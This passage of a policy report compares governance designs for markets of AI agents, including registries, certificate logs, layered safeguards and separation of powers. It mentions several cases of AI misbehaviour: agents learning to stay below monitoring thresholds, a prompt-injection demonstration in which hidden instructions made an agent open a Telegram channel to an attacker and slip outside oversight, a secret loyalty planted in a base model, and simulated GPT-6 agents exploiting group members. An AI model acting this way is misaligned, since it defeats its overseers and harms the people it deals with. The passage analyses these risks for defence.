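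Hu and Rong argue that Arbel and colleagues' proposed A-corp would help with only half of the problem. It would give victims an owner to sue, but that owner might be no more able to stop the system than Pertsev was.

They propose building rules into the infrastructure that agents use, so that a forbidden action fails instead of being punished later. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works whether or not drivers know the law. Two draft standards for Ethereum show how this might work. ERC-8004 sets up registries of agents' identities, reputations and test results, and other agents can't find an agent that is missing from them. ERC-8183 holds back payment until an evaluator confirms that the work is done. If the hospital had paid through such a system, payment to the wholesaler could have depended on a barcode scan of the crate.

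Neither standard is finished or widely used, and both apply only to agents that choose to take part, so an agent could move to a blockchain with looser rules. Rules that nobody can easily break are also hard to correct if they turn out to be unjust. Hu and Rong therefore want the rules to have democratic legitimacy, be transparent and open to challenge, and give nobody arbitrary power over others. They concede that no existing proposal does all of this. They still think the task is manageable, because infrastructure builders are fewer than agents and easier to find. Their approach would, in effect, add a few central points of control to a decentralised system.

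### How long a central lead could last

Being able to switch off a central system matters less once other people have systems that are just as capable. At present, others catch up quickly. The ranking in Mozilla's survey put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. Public rankings may understate the gap, since companies can keep their best models to themselves or, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, offer them only to selected partners.

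Followers have managed this with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

Developers who are behind can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A model may need a huge number of attempts to work out how to solve a hard problem, but another can learn the method from its written solutions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, and that model scored 47.0%. A central project could make distillation much harder by refusing to sell access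 to its model, but it would lose the income and outsiders could no longer test the model.

Capabilities also spread because they become cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1,000 would cost about $77 a year later. The cost falls about 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competition drives the price down. The operator of a central system without rivals could keep charging extra, so its prices might fall more slowly.

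The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it is a poor guide to what a follower would spend to train one. Commenters also pointed out that AI companies may be selling at a loss, and that real work involves retries and human checks, whose cost probably falls more slowly.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability.

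Whether a four-month lead is long enough depends on what the central project wants it for. If the project wants to keep a dangerous ability, such as designing a virus, away from everyone else, it can do so only until other models gain that ability, however far ahead its own AI is by then. If it wants to build defences or dominate rivals, the size of its advantage matters more. If its AI made its research ten times faster while its rivals continued at today's pace, the project would make 40 months' worth of progress in the four months they needed to reach its old position.

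## Mixed designs and the power of whoever runs the registry

Douceur's result suggests that a network of agents needs an authority to certify that different names belong to different parties. That authority can end up with much of the power that people built the network to disperse.

Tomašev and colleagues want a market of agents with many owners but one central directory. Each agent would register a public key there, and the directory would attach the agent's reputation, role and owner to that key. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would need proof of its owner's legal identity to enter the market. If an agent broke the rules, the market could revoke its credentials, freeze its deposit and mark its whole history for investigation. This would make cheating riskier, but it would also let whoever runs the directory shut any firm out of the market.

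### What a bad registry could do

Someone who captured the registry could abuse it without tampering with any agent. If the largest medical wholesaler gained control, it could take three months to list each new competitor. It could also register its own key under the hospital's name and place orders that other suppliers' software would accept as genuine.

Even a registry run honestly can do similar damage by mistake. If few agents are malicious, a fairly accurate automatic check may still flag more honest agents than malicious ones, and each false alarm could shut an honest agent out of the whole market.

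A government could also order the registry to remove an opposition party's agents. The party could keep running them, but no business that checked the registry would deal with them. A secret order to register a second key in a journalist's name might be worse, because the journalist might never notice it, whereas they would soon notice being removed.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of capture by powerful people or by a general intelligence that emerges from the market, either of which could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. They say the people in charge must remain accountable, but leave open how to ensure this.

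### Several registries

One way to limit the power of whoever runs a registry is to have more than one. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes registries run by single companies, by industry groups and by open public networks, and predicts that some organisations will use several. An operator rejected by one registry could try another, and no single order would remove an agent from all of them.

But the registries could contradict one another. A hijacked agent that one registry has revoked could keep trading with businesses that rely on a second registry until that registry copies the change. The delay depends on the design. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), a revocation takes effect in under a second in one system, but with the agent cards in Google's A2A protocol, it takes effect only when the other party next downloads the card.

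Registries may also disagree about whom to admit. Requiring approval from only one registry lets in more fraudsters, while requiring it from all of them shuts out more honest firms. Requiring a majority can reduce both errors, but only if the registries make their mistakes independently. They would also need a common way to name agents, but Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors use incompatible credential formats and trust different issuers.

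People may still prefer a single registry because it is convenient. *AgentHub* (2025) reports that nearly all mainstream software registries are centralised, and predicts that similar centralisation will be valuable for agents.

### How the web decides whom to trust

The web has used a mixed system for decades. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's name to its public key. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, issue these certificates. The browser accepts a certificate only if it traces back to an issuer on a list built into the browser or the operating system.

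Many organisations therefore issue certificates, but a few companies decide whose certificates are trusted. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) found that each company sets its own policy for its list of trusted issuers, influenced by ethics, politics and business, and that the lists were becoming less alike. The lists from Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were the most popular.

The same companies have taken over much of revocation. Issuers publish lists of cancelled certificates, but *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) reports that software mostly didn't use them because they were cumbersome to distribute, and that asking the issuer about each certificate raised privacy concerns. Browser makers began to ship their own block lists instead.

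Having many issuers did not make the web safer, because any of them could certify any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counted about 600 trusted issuers in 2011 and called each one a single point of failure. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of letting in an attacker, the yearly chance of at least one break-in would be 45%.

### DigiNotar

That year an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, described the events in *Black Tulip* (2012). The attacker entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com, which someone posted publicly on 28 August.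 By then an attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't tell whether there were more. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the attacker controlled, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Browser makers therefore had to stop trusting everything DigiNotar had issued, including the certificates of many legitimate Dutch websites. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar on 3 September, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center, and the company went bankrupt. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, yet ENISA reports that it had weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection.

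Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because it was fairly small. Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market, had suffered a similar attack in March, and ENISA thought an issuer of that size might be too big to fail. The managers of a single registry for all agents would know that removing it would be even harder.

### Public logs as a repair

False certificates led Google to build Certificate Transparency and require issuers to use it, according to Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020) in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*. Issuers record certificates in public logs, which don't prevent false certificates but make them much harder to hide. Google, for example, can watch the logs for a google.com certificate that it never requested.

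Each log uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove that one of eight entries is in the log, the operator supplies three other hashes, which anyone can combine with the entry's own hash to recalculate the final one. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. If the operator changes or deletes an old entry, the final hash no longer matches the copies that other people have saved. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare their copies.

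Logging introduced another gatekeeper, since Korzhitskii and Carlsson found that the logs keep their own lists of issuers whose certificates they accept.

### What carries over to agents

A registry for agents could log its own decisions in the same way. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes logging each time an identity is created, updated or revoked. The hospital could then discover a second key under its name, even if a government had secretly ordered the key. *Right to History* (2026) extends the idea to the agents' actions, and cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes.

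If a registry never lists a small wholesaler, a log of its entries won't show the omission. The registry would also have to log applications, answer them by a deadline and give reasons for refusals, and applicants would need to be able to appeal to someone outside the registry.

Web certificates also make a simpler claim than agent credentials do. A website's owner knows which certificates it asked for and can recognise a false one, but few outsiders could tell whether an entry about an agent's model or safety tests was false. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) points out that web certificates link the names of people and computers to keys, while an agent's behaviour depends on the model and instructions it is running at the time. A public list of agents could also reveal much about their owners' business. The registry could hide the details behind salted hashes, though outsiders would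 then find it harder to spot false entries.

The fix for the web also depended on companies powerful enough to make issuers use the logs. The most likely enforcers for agents are cloud companies, payment networks and the developers of the leading models, which already have considerable power over agents.

### Four layers around a market

Tomašev and colleagues would surround their central directory with four layers of protection.

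The market's rules form one layer. Agents would work in a controlled environment, with monitored connections to the outside world, and would pay for some of the costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because the text would make searches slower and less accurate for everybody. If trading sped up dangerously, automatic brakes could slow particular agents or pause all non-essential activity.

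Another layer sets standards for individual agents, which would have to resist attacks and stop when an authorised overseer told them to. Monitoring adds independent human overseers and software that looks for dangerous patterns. Regulation covers liability, insurance and limits on how much computing power one group may accumulate.

The directory, the rules and the controls for slowing or stopping activity would be centralised, while many different owners would run the agents. AI judges would decide whether a complicated job met its contract, several independent bodies could investigate the market, and courts would deal with the owners. Safe agents might still lose business, because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let the owners of safe agents charge more.

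They would also keep some of the monitoring thresholds secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. This makes the market harder to cheat, but it also makes the operator less accountable. The owner of a suspended agent can't easily contest a rule they can't see, so an independent judge would at least need to see it.

The layers are weaker if they all rely on one directory, because they could fail together. If there is a 2% chance that someone has captured the directory and can switch off every layer, the chance of missing a given violation can't fall below 2%, however many layers that rely on the directory the market adds.

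Agents might also leave the market without anyone intending it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), calls this substrate escape. It describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and receive messages from an attacker over Telegram. The market's brakes and logs wouldn't cover such a conversation.

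### One training project and many sellers

Davidson has suggested a different division, in which a single project would pre-train models and test them for catastrophic risks. The project could also do the further training needed for that work, such as making agents for AI research, but nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products and sell them.

No Western company would then have to rush its pre-training to beat another, although a race with China could continue. The companies would compete on price and quality, and the project could not use profits from selling to the public to buy political influence. Davidson thinks more work is needed to establish whether such limits would hold.

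A government body would have to watch the project closely, while customers and courts judged the companies. The companies would have the skill to find faults in the project's models, but they would depend on the project for new ones. A company that publicly accused the project of hiding a flaw might be the last to receive the next model. Because the project would be the companies' only supplier, a regulator would need to control its prices and require it to treat them all equally, much as regulators do with electricity grids.

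Nobody can reliably recall a dangerous model if each company has a copy of its weights. A project that runs the models itself can withdraw them immediately, but it may also see every customer's requests.

In either case, every product would inherit the faults of the same base model, perhaps including a secret loyalty planted during pre-training. Customers couldn't escape those faults by changing supplier. The project could also use the most capable research agents before anyone else could examine them.

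### Separation of powers among agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to systems in which an agent plans, carries out and evaluates its own work. Ruan would divide these functions among three branches, as many constitutions do. One would set the rules for a task, another would do the work on attested hardware, and a third would check the result before anyone could use it. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose digital token would pay for the system, so the foundation has a financial interest in the design.

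*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops a version in which agents make the rules, software applies them and people settle disputes. A proposed rule needs at least five sponsoring agents, and 60% of the agents must take part in the vote. The system then turns the rule into a program on a blockchain. Humans write the basic constitution, which agents can't change. For example, the agents could vote to forbid substitute medicines without a pharmacist's approval. The software would then block the hydroxyzine order, and if it got through anyway, a human panel could take money from the owner of the agent responsible.

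Many owners would run the agents, but the constitution, the shared blockchain and the human panel would be central. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven panel members, each of whom puts down a deposit that they lose if found to be corrupt. In their calculation, each deposit is a seventh of the project's value and an attacker has to bribe five members, so the bribes cost about 71% of that value. They conclude that bribery would be irrational. On these figures, a thief who could take half the project's value would lose money, but one who could take all of it would profit.

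The registry is the weakest part of the design. An agent called the Registrar enrols the others and records who owns them. Ruan and Zhang assume that the Registrar is trustworthy and leave the effects of compromising it to future work. A dishonest Registrar could enrol one person's many agents under different owners' names, and each agent would have a vote. The system looks for agents that vote alike, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that small groups may escape notice. They also say that the design has no defence left if most agents are hostile and the human panel is compromised.

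In April the design was still untested. Ruan and Zhang had planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, but the experiments were in progress and all their claims were predictions.

### Overlapping authorities

Each of these mixtures has one body that is hard to replace, whether a directory, a training project or a Registrar. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied what she called polycentric systems, which have no such body. In these systems, several largely independent authorities coexist, compete and sometimes cooperate.

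Ostrom found that people who share a fishery or an irrigation system can often manage it without a central government or a private owner, if certain conditions hold. Successful groups knew who could use the resource, and had rules that suited local conditions and that users could help change. They monitored one another, gave small penalties for first offences and larger ones for repeat offences, and had a way to settle disputes. Governments respected the groups' right to make their own rules, and large systems contained smaller ones that handled local matters.

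Ruan and Zhang, who use these conditions to evaluate their own design, also cite her laboratory experiments. Groups that could not communicate achieved 37% of the possible benefit from a shared resource, while those that could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties achieved 97% to 100%.

For agents, hospitals might run one registry for medical suppliers, couriers might run another, and a national body might hear appeals. A registry might limit the size of a supplier's orders after a first offence, and revoke its registration only for repeated or serious ones. The conditions are harder to meet on the open internet, where it is unclear who belongs to the group. Reid and colleagues note that one organisation can correct all its own agents, but cannot correct every agent once several organisations share a set of rules. Open environments have no central authority, so any governance has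 to come from overlapping bodies.

Overlapping authorities restrain one another partly because people can leave. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) worked out when the threat of leaving is strong enough to restrain them. In their main example, each group shares a fixed cost of 1 per round, and every member except the leader also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. Compared with staying alone, joining a group of two saves such a member 0.5, less than the 0.6 lost, but joining a group of three saves 0.67.

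The leader can take 0.4 a round from a member, who can't leave for five rounds. Each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so the leader expects to gain 1.96. If the member then leaves for good, the leader bears a larger share of the fixed cost. The leader's expected loss is 2.26 in a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of a member leaving is therefore enough to deter the leader in groups of up to seven, so 30 agents would need at least five groups.

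Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with 30 copies of the model GPT-6 Luna. At least two groups of suitable size existed in 117 of the 200 periods, but leaders still took most of the gains. Their share was 91.9% when the agents started separately and 104.4% when they all started in one group, which means that in the second case the other members did worse than they would have alone. Every exploited member left at the first opportunity, but leaders could often replace them. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, began new exploitation in 41.8% of the same situations, compared with 31.8% for Luna, and its explanations more often mentioned that new members would arrive.

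These were simple games, but they suggest that having several registries isn't enough. A registry that can easily replace operators who leave has little reason to treat its operators well. Operators also can't credibly threaten to leave if they would lose their names and their records of past trades. They need to be able to take both to another registry. Any penalties need to move with them, or cheats could escape their past by switching registries.

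The table compares the designs as their supporters intend them to work, except in the last row.

| | Central system | Open network | Four-layer market | One training project, many sellers | Separation of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Operator is obvious | Needs credentials and shared logs | Directory names every owner | Seller is obvious, but the fault may be in the base model | Registrar links every agent to a person |
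| Independence of the forum | Weak, especially if the state is the operator | Courts and rivals are separate from the operator | Several overseers, but one market operator | Sellers depend on the project they would criticise | Human panel is separate from the agents |
| Sanctions | Suspension hurts every user | Suspension is easy, but some operators can't pay | Lost deposits, suspension, insurance | Customers can change seller but not base model | Lost deposits, frozen agents |
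| Privacy | Operator sees everything | Each party sees only its own dealings | Market operator sees most dealings | Project may see requests if it runs the models | Public ledger exposes many dealings |
| Recall | Immediate | Impossible for open weights | Market can exclude an agent but not delete it | Immediate only if the project keeps the weights | Panel can freeze an agent only inside the system |
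| Worst failure | A few people use it to seize power | Nobody can stop a dangerous agent | Captor turns the safeguards on participants | Every product has the same hidden flaw or loyalty | Dishonest Registrar controls the votes |
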